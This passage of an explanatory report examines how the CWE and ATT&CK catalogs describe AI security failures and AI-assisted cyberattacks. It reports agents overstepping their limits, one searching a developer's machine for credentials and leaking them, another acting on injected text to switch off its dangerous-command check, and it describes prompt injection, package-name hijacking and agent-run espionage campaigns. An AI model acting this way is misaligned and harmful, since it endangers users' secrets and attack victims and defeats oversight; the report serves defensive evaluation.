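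CWE fits the second incident better. A user asked an agent to find out why part of a program was returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's machine for credentials, took secrets from a settings file and put them into a command that exposed them in an outside service's logs. CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information, describes the result. CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges, describes what made it possible, because the agent could read a file it did not need for the task. CWE-250 also suggests a sensible repair, blocking the tool from reading files that hold secrets.

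Neither label records that the agent went looking for a credential. A more careful model with the same access might have asked the user for a test credential instead. CWE-250 would apply equally to both tools, even though someone choosing a model needs to know about this difference.

### Packages that do not exist

Most programs use packages, which are code that developers download from public registries. Models sometimes write code that imports a package nobody has published. This usually causes an error at first. But an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can register one and publish malicious code under it, and the next developer who follows the model's suggestion will install that code. In an experiment that Al Hasan and Biswas cite, Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models on 576,000 code samples and recorded over 205,000 different invented names.

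Researchers have studied package hallucination, in which a model names a software package that doesn't exist, as a model behavior rather than a type of software flaw. CWE can describe some of the aftermath. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security, matches supply chain risks to CWE-829, which covers including code from an untrusted source, and CWE-494, which covers downloading code without checking its integrity. Neither fits well before the attack, because the line of code that names the missing package is a harmless error until an attacker registers that name. An integrity check wouldn't help much, because the developer would receive exactly the package the attacker published.

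Only one of the 547 incidents involved an invented package, while six of the 185 papers dealt with the problem. Al Hasan and Biswas take this as a sign that academics concentrate on the risks of older code-completion tools. They may be right, but developers are also unlikely to complain about an invented package. If the installation fails, they look for another package, and if it succeeds, they may never learn that anything was wrong.

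### Ordinary flaws in software built on models

GitHub also publishes security advisories, which are notices of a vulnerability in a package, usually with a severity rating and a CWE label. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched the advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for words such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and found 295 that matched. The most common labels were code injection (24 advisories), command injection (22) and deserialization of untrusted data (22). The matching advisories used 99 different CWE entries, but the researchers saw no evidence of a new kind of weakness.

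That result is likely because people who label an advisory choose from the existing CWE entries, so a new kind of flaw would get the closest match. Maintainers also publish advisories about flaws that someone can patch in a package, and they have no obvious reason to publish one when an agent ignores an instruction.

To examine the model's role in these flaws, the researchers excluded 35 advisories for packages with little connection to language models and drew 100 at random from the remaining 260. Two people labelled them using the nonprofit OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of security risks in software built on language models. They gave 37 advisories more than one label. The most common label was supply chain (44 advisories), which covers compromised models, data, tools and dependencies. Next were excessive agency (20), which means a model has too much autonomy or too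 many permissions, and prompt injection (18), in which text in a model's input makes it follow an outsider's instructions.

The 44% for supply chain is hard to interpret because GitHub's database consists of flaws in packages that other software depends on, and an annotator could defend that label for many of them. The overlap between the lists is more informative. Nine advisories in the sample had the CWE label for operating-system command injection, and the annotators also marked five of these as excessive agency. The CWE labels alone do not distinguish those five from the other four.

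### A correct label that omits the model

Shifat and colleagues use spacy-llm, a package for using language models in text analysis, as an example. The package builds its prompts from templates, which are texts with gaps for a program to fill in. Templates can also contain expressions, which the template engine runs as code, so an attacker who could get an expression into a template could run any code on the server. The security advisory correctly labels this weakness CWE-94, code injection, but the researchers object that the label does not record that the attack travels through prompt templates and model-generated content.

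CWE-1336, which covers template engines, fits this flaw more exactly, but it doesn't mention prompts either. The example is also a little weaker than the researchers suggest. A template engine evaluates expressions while assembling the prompt, so an attacker who can edit the template needs no help from the model. The model matters if the attacker can only influence text that the model writes and that later ends up in a template. CWE-94 is the right label for both routes, but a defender would restrict who can edit templates to block the first and distrust the model's output to block the second.

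A clearer example from the sample is an advisory in which an attacker's text in a prompt steers the arguments that a model sends to a tool. The software forwards those arguments unchecked to an interface that executes them. Seven of the 100 advisories had this combination of prompt injection, poor handling of the model's output and excessive agency.

The usual fix for command injection is to neutralise special characters, so that nobody can insert a second command into an argument. In a system like this one, that fix is only partial, because an attacker can still persuade the model to misuse a permitted command, such as by deleting a file the model is allowed to delete. Preventing that requires limiting what the model may do or having a person approve its actions. In the benchmarks of AI-written code, a correct CWE label usually led to the right fix, but here a maintainer who follows the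 label may block only the last step of the attack and leave the earlier steps possible.

### How CWE has responded

MITRE was adding AI weaknesses to the catalog well before these studies appeared. Its AI view, published with version 4.20 in April 2026, consists mostly of familiar weaknesses that often occur in AI products, such as path traversal and missing authorisation. Four of the 17 entries are specific to AI. The oldest, CWE-1039, concerns recognition systems that an attacker can fool with altered input, such as a doctored image. CWE-1426 covers unchecked output and CWE-1427 covers prompt injection. CWE-1434, added in September 2025, applies when a developer runs a model with settings that produce an unacceptably high error rate.

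All four describe a product that handles a model badly, and none covers a model that carries out a legitimate task by forbidden means or gives a false account of its work.

The view also lists "Excessive Agency" as another name for CWE-250, the entry on unnecessary privileges. This helps people who know the OWASP term find the CWE entry, but the entry covers only excessive permissions, while OWASP's category also includes excessive autonomy. An agent that fixes bugs has to be able to change files, so the agent that deleted 3,421 lines may have had no unnecessary privileges. Specialists also disagree on the match. Singh and colleagues pair excessive agency with missing authorisation and missing authentication instead. They found no direct CWE equivalent for misinformation, another OWASP risk, because it comes from what models generate and not from a mistake in the software.

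Model behaviour is difficult to describe as a software flaw, as the entry for prompt injection shows. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* places CWE-1427 under command injection. It gives the example of a program that asks the user for two CWE numbers and inserts them into a prompt asking a chatbot to explain the difference. When an attacker enters a number followed by an instruction to write a poem about parrots in the style of a pirate, the chatbot writes the poem. The suggested fix is to reject any input that isn't a CWE number.

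That fix works because the program expects input in a fixed format, so it would be useless for an agent whose job is to read email. Language models have no equivalent of SQL's parameterised query, because they receive both commands and data as text, and MITRE concedes that a model often cannot distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones. In a second example, a developer has put a secret token in the model's instructions, and the main repair is to add an instruction not to reveal it, though MITRE also recommends keeping secrets out of the instructions altogether.

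The entry also carries a note that jailbreaking or indirect prompt injection might need a different CWE, but the note does not name one. Jailbreaking means prompting a model to ignore its restrictions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model later reads. Indirect injection is a particular danger for agents because they read a lot of material that strangers wrote.

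In practice, people still label such cases CWE-1427. GCVE's CWE-1427 page, in a public vulnerability database, includes a record for MoviePilot, a program with an agent that reads web pages and torrent data. Text hidden in that material could make the agent run commands on the computer and switch off the check for dangerous commands. The record's only CWE label is CWE-1427.

The label, CWE-1427, is still rare. GCVE listed 19 vulnerabilities under it in mid-October 2026, and CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 29 in mid-November. For comparison, VulnCheck, one of many organisations that issue CVE records, had published more than 8,000 in the previous 180 days. At least one use of the label looks like a typing error for CWE-427. vuln.today's page on CWE-1427 includes a Johnson Controls tool that can load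 an attacker's file in place of the real one, a flaw that fits CWE-427 well and has nothing to do with prompts.

Counting records labeled CWE-1427, the label for prompt injection, greatly underestimates how common prompt injection is. The annotators working with Shifat and colleagues found it in 18 of their 100 advisories, all published after the label became available in November 2024. Fewer than four of the 18 had that label, while five were labeled as command injection and four as cross-site scripting.

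In a research note on its AI view, MITRE acknowledges that common attacks on AI are still difficult to separate from the weaknesses underneath them, and that the industry's efforts to do so are in their early stages. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0 brought the catalog to 956 weaknesses in October 2026 and allowed entries to name stages of AI development. The entry for CWE-1427 now records that testers can look for the weakness by prompting and that it can arise in training, which is a real change because it treats the model itself as a possible source of the flaw. The entry still includes the note about indirect injection.

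### The case for treating AI as software

Some security specialists think that most of this attention to AI is misplaced. In July 2025, researchers held a meeting on software supply chains with 12 participants from six US government agencies. According to *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026), participants argued that systems based on language models are still software, and that people can file CVE records for them and add CWE labels as usual. On this view, anyone who analyses such systems as AI is "missing the bulk of the problem". The meeting's rules forbid naming the speakers, so readers can't tell how many of the 12 agreed.

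The advisories support them. Nearly every common label that Shifat and colleagues found is older than modern language models, and about two-thirds of the advisories had a severity rating of high or critical. One concerned unsafe deserialization in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. A company that runs vLLM needs to install the patch, and a theory of model behaviour won't help with that. Ordinary repairs can also prevent AI-specific problems. If someone had fixed the flaw in the Medicare portal, OpenAI's agent could not have used it, whatever the agent was trying to do.

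MITRE also argues that CWE defines most weaknesses by potentially insecure behaviour, whether that behaviour comes from the design, the code, the configuration or the data that shaped a model. If so, CWE could in principle add an entry for agents that act outside their instructions. Evaluators already manage to use CWE-862, missing authorisation, which depends on a policy about who may do what, so an entry that depends on what a particular user asked for could be usable too. The gaps in the catalog therefore look more like unfinished work than a limit on what a catalog of weaknesses could contain.

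The argument is persuasive for software built on models, where the typical reported flaw is an old one, but much less so for agents. "The bulk of the problem" is a claim about quantity, and the evidence for it comes from databases of product flaws. A developer who loses 23 days of work to an agent has no vulnerability to report unless someone can point to a defect in the tool, so the loss is recorded in an issue tracker and not in those databases. The participants at the July meeting did not dismiss such problems. According to Hamer and colleagues, they also complained of models that forget earlier conversations, warned that attackers could exploit invented package names, and wanted language models kept far away from weapons systems.

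## How well does a catalog of attack techniques measure what AI can do in a cyberattack?

A test based on CWE can't show whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, so evaluators usually borrow ATT&CK to find out. They put a model in an isolated practice system, give it a goal that requires a particular technique, and check whether it succeeds. The score measures capability, but readers often take it as a measure of risk, and estimating risk requires much more evidence.

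Three evaluations from 2024 and early 2025 used ATT&CK in quite different ways. The models they tested are obsolete, so the scores are out of date, but the designs are still worth comparing.

### One challenge per technique

For the *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, Anurin, Ng and colleagues (2024) wrote 15 hacking challenges and tied each to an ATT&CK technique. In one, the model has to find a password in a very long command history. ATT&CK had 637 techniques and sub-techniques at the time, so the benchmark covers a little over 2% of them. The researchers spread the challenges across the catalog's tactics and present them as a sample.

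The researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 80 configurations. Each configuration got at least ten attempts at every challenge it was tested on, and a model counted as capable of a challenge if it succeeded at least once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall, but no model was good at everything, and the smaller models failed most of the challenges.

The researchers count a single success as enough because they think a well-funded attacker would probably find a better way to prompt the model than they did. Their results support this. GPT-4o's success rate was about 25 percentage points higher when it wrote its commands in the text format XML rather than JSON, a choice that has nothing to do with hacking. But the rule gives the same score to a model that succeeds once and a model that succeeds every time. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance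 of at least one success in ten attempts.

Anurin and colleagues report that the challenges cover all 14 tactics, but they label one challenge inconsistently. In it, the model creates a signing key and signs a program with it. Their table lists this challenge under Defense Evasion, but their results give it the technique number T1587, which belongs to Resource Development. If the table is right, the benchmark doesn't test Resource Development and covers only 13 tactics.

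A test item can also leave out the difficult part of a technique. The challenge for Initial Access imitates spear phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to a chosen person. The researchers tell the model that the target opens every link, so success isn't evidence that the model can deceive anyone.

### Technique and role

*OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025), a framework from MITRE itself, sorts tests by ATT&CK tactic and by the role the model plays. According to Cyber Security News, the roles include a knowledge assistant that helps a human attacker and an agent that works alongside other attack software. A model might explain lateral movement (getting from one machine in a network to the next) very well but be unable to do it, and the framework counts these as separate results.

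MITRE's tests come in three forms, according to Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues in *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*: multiple-choice questions about scenarios, analysis of made-up data from a Windows network, and multi-step attacks in a simulated network. DeepSeek-R1 was the first model to answer more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but that score doesn't show how well it would have done inside a network. In the simulator, models from the Llama and Mixtral families acted as attackers and did markedly better than earlier models.

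Missotten and colleagues point out that the simulator restricts a model to a fixed list of actions. The model therefore doesn't have to type exact commands. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini at Google DeepMind, wrong options and invented parameters in its commands were a common cause of failure. Results from a simulator may therefore overstate what a model can do.

But an attacker can supply the same kind of help. Incalmo is a toolkit that lets a model plan an attack while other software works out the commands. Anthropic reported that every model tested with Incalmo at least partly succeeded in a simulation of the breach at Equifax, a credit agency. Models working directly from a command line had achieved very little in attacks on several machines.

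### Stages of a whole attack

Rodriguez and colleagues asked which stages of an attack AI would make easier. They propose a cost score that would combine measures such as how long a task takes with and without AI and how much skill the user needs.

The evaluators published mainly success rates for the experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash, along with a chart of where costs might fall. The model succeeded in 40% of tests of operational security (avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible), 30% of those for malware development, 11% for information gathering and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. The evaluators judged that it could not give attackers any breakthrough capability.

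| Design | Use of the catalog | Unit of measurement | Models | Result at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3CB, by Anurin and colleagues | one technique per challenge | at least one success on a challenge | 14, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | leading models solved many challenges, smaller ones few |
| OCCULT, by Kouremetis and colleagues | tactics crossed with the model's role | correct answers, or progress in a simulated network | DeepSeek-R1, Llama and Mixtral families | over 90% on questions for DeepSeek-R1 |
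| DeepMind framework, by Rodriguez and colleagues | techniques placed along whole attacks | success rate by skill, meant to lead to a change in cost | Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental | 11 of 50 challenges |

### Finding the stages nobody tests

Gemini scored lowest, at 6%, on exploiting vulnerabilities, the skill on which most AI cyber evaluations concentrated. An evaluator who tested only that skill would have missed its 40% score on operational security. Both percentages are rough because each comes from only part of a set of 50 challenges, but the difference is large.

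Rodriguez and colleagues connect the evasion score to the later stages of an attack, when an intruder installs software and controls it from outside. They suggest that defenders check how well they would detect an intruder at those stages. They also propose using the method in reverse, to measure how much a given defence would raise costs for an attacker who uses AI.

In 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, advised building threat models on established frameworks. A threat model describes who might attack, what they want and how they would do it. ATT&CK is probably better used this way than as a list of test items, because evaluators then have to decide which attack they are worried about before they pick a technique.

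Missotten and colleagues used the catalog to compare six benchmarks of penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system with the owner's permission. The benchmarks were 3CB, AI-Pentest-Benchmark, NYU-CTF-Bench, GoAD, AutoAttacker and MHBench. For each of five of the 14 tactics, the table gives the share of each benchmark's tasks that represent it. Persistence means keeping access to a compromised system, command and control means directing compromised machines from outside, and exfiltration means copying data out.

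| Benchmark | Reconnaissance | Persistence | Lateral movement | Command and control | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3CB | 6% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| AI-Pentest-Benchmark | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NYU-CTF-Bench | 0% | 11% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| GoAD | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoAttacker | 6% | 11% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| MHBench | 11% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 9% |

Four of the six benchmarks have no tasks on command and control, and four have none on exfiltration. These gaps would be hard to see without a shared catalog, because each benchmark describes its tasks differently.

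However, the percentages depend on how people applied the labels. For five of the benchmarks, Missotten and colleagues worked from techniques or similar concepts that each benchmark's own authors had specified. They doubt that the 11% for persistence in NYU-CTF-Bench represents what an intruder does in a company network, because that benchmark's puzzles mostly involve a single machine.

Covering tactics evenly doesn't make a benchmark realistic. 3CB has the most even coverage in the table, but its scenarios have about one target machine each. MHBench covers fewer tactics, but its networks have 25 to 50 machines, and Missotten and colleagues consider it one of the more realistic benchmarks. They would rather see more tests of what happens after a break-in than an equal number of tests for every tactic.

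To support this, they cite an estimate that attackers spend about 80% of their time on lateral movement. The estimate comes from a security company's 2016 white paper, which is no longer at its original address, so it is weak evidence for the exact share. Their other evidence is that intruders remained undetected for a median of 11 days in 2024, which suggests that much of an attack happens after the break-in but doesn't show how attackers spent that time.

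### Why five steps are not an attack

Suppose an attack has five steps, and evaluators test a model on each step separately in ten practice networks. The model succeeds at each step in eight of the ten networks, though not necessarily the same eight. These scores are compatible with very different rates of completing the whole attack, from 0% if the model fails one step in every network to 80% if all its failures are in the same two networks. Multiplying the five success rates gives 33% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), but this assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the others.

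| What else is true | Chance of completing all five steps |
|---|---|
| Failures are independent, and the model gets one try per step | 33% |
| The same two networks defeat the model at every step | 80% |
| Each network defeats the model at exactly one step | 0% |
| Failures are independent, and the model gets three tries per step | 96% |

The last row assumes that the tries are independent and that nobody notices the failures. If a failed try sets off an alarm that ends the attack, the chance of success falls back to 33%. An evaluation without defenders can therefore greatly overstate what a model could do in a defended network.

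Counting a single success as proof of capability makes the problem worse. A model that succeeds at each of five steps 10% of the time could easily pass all five under the rule used for 3CB. If it gets one try per step and the failures are independent, it will complete the attack once in 100,000 runs on average.

Separate tests also give the model a clean start each time. In a real attack, the model has to recognize when something it found earlier is useful, such as a password that opens the machine it has just reached. If one step fails, it may also find another route that doesn't require that step. Scores for individual ATT&CK techniques don't measure either ability.

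### What evaluators use in 2026

Evaluators have moved towards long scenarios, partly because short challenges have become too easy for the best models. The best scores on Cybench, a widely used set of hacking challenges, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* by the AI security company Irregular. Irregular has also built a private set of multi-step scenarios. Its *CyScenarioBench* lists what these scenarios measure, including whether a model chooses well when an attack could go several ways and whether it recovers after misunderstanding the network. These skills matter throughout an attack and aren't specific to any one technique.

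The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on both short tasks and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out an entire attack. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

Results from May 2026 show that a model can do much better on one kind of test than on the other. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 could reliably solve all six of the longest short-format tasks, each of which would take an expert over eight hours, though it needed more than the usual computing budget for one of them. It completed the range The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed that range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

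A similar gap appears in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. Because AISI has few ranges, it treats the range result as weaker evidence. It also notes that when a model stalls, its progress record doesn't show whether it lacked the skill for that step or lost track of a long plan. Evaluators could find out by testing the step on its own, which is a good reason to keep tests of single techniques.

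ATT&CK also helps check what a range leaves out. Both ranges in the May results begin after the attacker has got into the network, so neither tests Initial Access. A reader who saw only "completed a 32-step attack" might not realise that.

By December 2026 the strongest models had beaten a much harder range, AISI's Zero Energy, which simulates a company network with stronger security controls. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a fastest run of 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. In October 2025, before AISI built Zero Energy, *PACEbench* (2025) had tested seven leading models and concluded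 that models at the time did not yet pose a general threat in cyberattacks.

AISI had not planted a route into Zero Energy for the models to find, so nobody could list beforehand the techniques an attacker would need. Evaluators can still use ATT&CK to describe the route a model took, but they don't need the catalog to choose the items in a test like this.

The result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the models, because AISI had switched off their safeguards against cyber misuse. Thesis9 also notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

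### From capability to risk

Even a perfect measurement of capability would leave out most of what determines risk. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) starts from the usual parts of a risk assessment: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will happen, and estimating how much damage it will do. Testing a technique identifies a hazard and helps estimate how often it will happen, since attackers won't use a tool that doesn't work.

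Whether attackers adopt a tool that works depends on factors such as whether it saves money, reaches more victims or requires less expertise. The damage then depends on who adopts it and whether it lets them do anything new.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Models can write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An industry group's count of attacks fell suddenly that year, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free internet domain names. Writing the email may never have been the hard part, though Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede that attackers may simply have been slow to adopt the technology.

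Lukošiūtė and Swanda also ran their own test, with 100 requests for help with ATT&CK techniques, worded as a programmer might ask an assistant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with at least 90% of the requests and answered between 33% and 55% of them correctly. They rated the risk as moderate because the models sped up work that attackers already knew how to do, but wouldn't have enabled a complete novice to carry out a whole attack.

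One objection is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so evaluators should test broadly and treat the results as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their framework is incomplete but reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities.

In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, half the participants had AI tools from 2025 and half did not. In most comparisons, the tools made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed a whole attack.

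In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to the agent Claude Code, running models from early 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking. The challenges would have had the same ATT&CK labels both times, but the cost and the expertise required had changed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda say evaluators neglect these factors. Their moderate rating had become outdated within about 16 months, as they had warned it might.

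Rodriguez and colleagues estimated how much work each stage of an attack takes by asking ten security experts at Google what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks, such as WannaCry, without AI. On average, weaponisation (preparing the malware or other means of attack) accounted for 36% of the work, reconnaissance for 19% and exploitation for just under 10%. A model that did all the exploitation would therefore save the attacker about a tenth of the work, however high its test score. Eliminating both weaponisation and reconnaissance work would still leave about 45%. However, the stages overlap, and some tests of exploitation probably measure work that the experts counted as weaponisation.

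The estimates are rough and assume a median expert at Google who is paid $500,000 a year. They are also a poor guide to ordinary crime, because the attacks were chosen for their exceptional impact. A single attack can also dominate an average. The final stage, in which attackers pursue their goal, cost an average of $525,000 in the attacks where it was a bottleneck, but $16,500 when the SolarWinds attack of 2020 is excluded.

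Evaluators can't tell from a fall in cost how many more attacks will follow. For that, they need evidence of what attackers do with AI, including the misuse that companies have recorded and sorted by ATT&CK technique.

Sperisen and colleagues argue that evaluations should now include active defenders, to show how models fare against people who fight back, though these tests cost more and the results depend on how good the defenders are. They add that tests of attack alone ignore whatever help AI gives the defence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the Zero Energy results, without waiting for tests with active defenders (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

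## What does a catalog of attack techniques miss in real incidents involving AI?

In a capability test built on ATT&CK, an evaluator picks a technique and writes a task for it. An analyst of a real incident starts from what happened and looks for the entries that describe it, and may find that some of it has no entry. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched ATT&CK entries to the behavior of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious cyber activity with its Claude models.

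### A year of misuse, sorted by technique

Anthropic wrote a summary of what each account had done. Guru and colleagues extracted the attack techniques from these summaries and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. All 13,873 of their observations, about 17 per account, fitted an entry, and together they covered all 14 tactics and 482 different entries. The exact share of the catalog is unclear, because Guru and colleagues call the 482 "techniques" in one place and "sub-techniques" in another, and a few come from ATT&CK's separate list for mobile phones. The share is large either way, since MITRE lists 216 techniques and 475 sub-techniques for business networks in version 18.

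Most users wanted help preparing an attack. Malware development appeared in 560 accounts (67%), and about 65% of users disguised files or code to avoid detection by security software. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement. Between the first and second halves of the year, searching for accounts inside a compromised network became 8.9% more common and phishing 8.6% less common.

### Adding up the risk

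ATT&CK does not grade how dangerous an attacker is, so Guru and colleagues built a separate score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score, which has three parts. Threat (up to 35 points) covers how clear the user's bad intent is, how skilled the user seems, and what the user does to avoid detection. Vulnerability (up to 35) covers how much the model could contribute to the harm and how far the user's means of access lets the model act automatically, so Claude Code scores higher than a chat window. Impact (up to 30) covers actual or potential consequences.

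Security risk formulas traditionally multiply these three quantities, so a zero in one makes the whole risk zero. This works for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks any of them fails. But Guru and colleagues wanted to know which cases deserve a defender's attention, and they describe two that multiplication would hide. In one, a novice playing with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. In the other, a criminal writes working malware but has no known victim. The points in this table are invented to show the difference.

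| Case | Threat (of 35) | Vulnerability (of 35) | Impact (of 30) | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with an accidental exploit | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Criminal with malware but no known victim | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Attacker who is middling in every part | 20 | 20 | 18 | 58 | 20 |

(The last column multiplies the share of available points in each part and rescales the result to 100.)

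Addition keeps the first two cases visible, but it gives the second and third almost the same total, so the total doesn't show whether anyone was harmed. Guru and colleagues accept that their score doesn't predict success. Their argument for addition is also a little weaker than it looks, because the impact part includes potential consequences, and working malware would rarely score zero on those.

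The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. Over the same period, the median number of techniques per account stayed at 16.

### The attacker with the maximum score

One attacker, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, scored 100. Anthropic disclosed the attacker's activities in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. According to MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, the attacker was probably a Chinese espionage group that targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government.

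The group ran Claude Code on a machine set up for security testing and connected it to ordinary open-source hacking tools. The agent scanned targets, exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected credentials and used them to reach other systems, deciding what to examine next as it went. AI Incident Database's *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage* (2025) puts the AI's share of the attack at 80% to 90%. People chose the targets, oversaw the main escalations and directed the final download of stolen data.

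GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, which is comparable to dozens of medium-risk users, and several low-risk users used more than 30 techniques. Across all 832 accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so differences in the number of techniques explain roughly 7% of the variation in scores. Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 stood out because its agent linked the stages of the attack by itself, and ATT&CK had no entry for that.

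Suppose two groups carry out the same attack, one using an AI agent and the other asking a chatbot for advice and typing every command by hand. An analyst could correctly give both attacks the same 30 labels from a catalog of attack techniques. But the labels would not show that the group with the agent could attack more organisations at once, because it would not need a skilled person at every step.

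MITRE's own mapping of the campaign lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques. The AI's autonomy appears in the notes beside the labels. The label Automated Collection probably comes closest to capturing it, since its note describes gathering data "without human direction", but it covers only one stage. Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence records that the attackers got access to an AI model, and would apply equally to a scammer who used one to write emails.

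MITRE also used a new entry called Generate Content for the agent's running record of the services it had found and the credentials it had taken. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* defines the entry mainly as creating material to deceive people, such as fake personas and phishing messages. The agent's notes are a different kind of material, and they may well have helped it carry information from one stage to the next. Someone who compares campaigns by their labels will miss how the attack worked, which the full page explains.

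The two mappings also differ. Guru and colleagues name three techniques as indications of how GTG-1002 operated: logging in to other machines over SSH (a standard tool for remote access), exploiting remote services, and archiving collected data. None is among MITRE's 26. Some disagreement is natural because MITRE relied on published reports while Anthropic had its own records, but it means the number of techniques counted in an attack depends partly on who maps it.

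### How much the mapping proves

ATT&CK had a label for every one of the 13,873 observations, but the way Guru and colleagues collected them could hide gaps in the catalog. From the accounts Anthropic banned, they selected the 832 with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK, then counted the techniques they could extract from the summaries. Behaviour that resembled no technique may never have become an observation. A fairer test would take a random sample of banned accounts, let labellers answer "no entry fits", and have two people label each case independently. Guru and colleagues report no such test.

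The selection may also have weakened the correlation between the number of techniques and risk. Accounts with very little activity are hard to map, so the sample probably excludes many of them. If those accounts had few techniques and low risk scores, including them would have strengthened the correlation.

Anthropic also designed the risk score, and Claude graded the users' skill. Guru and colleagues checked whether that grade was driving the results. When they removed it, the six highest-scoring attackers stayed in the same order and the overall ranking barely changed. They also found that users who attempted lateral movement scored 10.5 points higher on average than those who did not, which suggests that the type of technique carries some information even if the number of techniques carries little. However, they say lateral movement is among the activities their score weights most heavily,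 so the weighting may account for part of the difference.

The bigger problem is that no part of the score directly measures how independently an agent worked. To reach 100, GTG-1002 needed full points for impact, and it had broken into government targets in several countries. A state-backed group could have earned those points without an agent. The claim that orchestration made this attacker exceptional therefore depends on a plausible interpretation of one case. Anthropic could test that interpretation by grading how much the AI did unprompted in each of the 832 accounts and checking whether that grade predicts harm better than the number of techniques does.

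Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used commercial AI to break into 11 Mexican government organisations and a municipal water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the attack, with evidence that Claude and OpenAI's GPT models had done core parts of the work. Dragos, an industrial security company, examined the attack on the utility. Its *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* reports that the AI noticed a neighbouring network for controlling physical equipment, although nobody had prompted it about such systems. Dragos considers this kind of initiative more distinctive than the attack's sophistication. ATT&CK has entries for exploring a network, but an analyst would choose the same ones if the attacker had asked for the water controls by name,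 so they don't record that the AI acted unprompted.

### Ranking attackers is not ATT&CK's job

MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as a knowledge base that gives defenders a common language. MITRE could reply that it never offered ATT&CK as a way to rank attackers, so it is a little unfair to complain that the number of techniques doesn't predict risk.

The number of techniques an attacker uses may never have been a good guide to skill, with or without AI. In a talk listed on the programme of MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argued that attackers have mostly used the same small set of techniques for years. In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru and colleagues suggest that using 16 techniques might have indicated a well-funded, mature operation five years ago, but they give no figures from that time.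 In their data, the number of techniques now has little to do with skill, since the least skilled users averaged about 16 and the most skilled about 20.

The reply is right about ranking, but it leaves defenders without a shared term for an attack that an agent mostly ran by itself. A defender can block a stolen password without knowing whether a person or a program typed it. But a security team that expects an intruder to pause between steps may respond too slowly to an agent that doesn't.

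The gap is more serious for evaluators, because testing each of GTG-1002's 30 techniques separately would miss the ability that Anthropic considers most dangerous.

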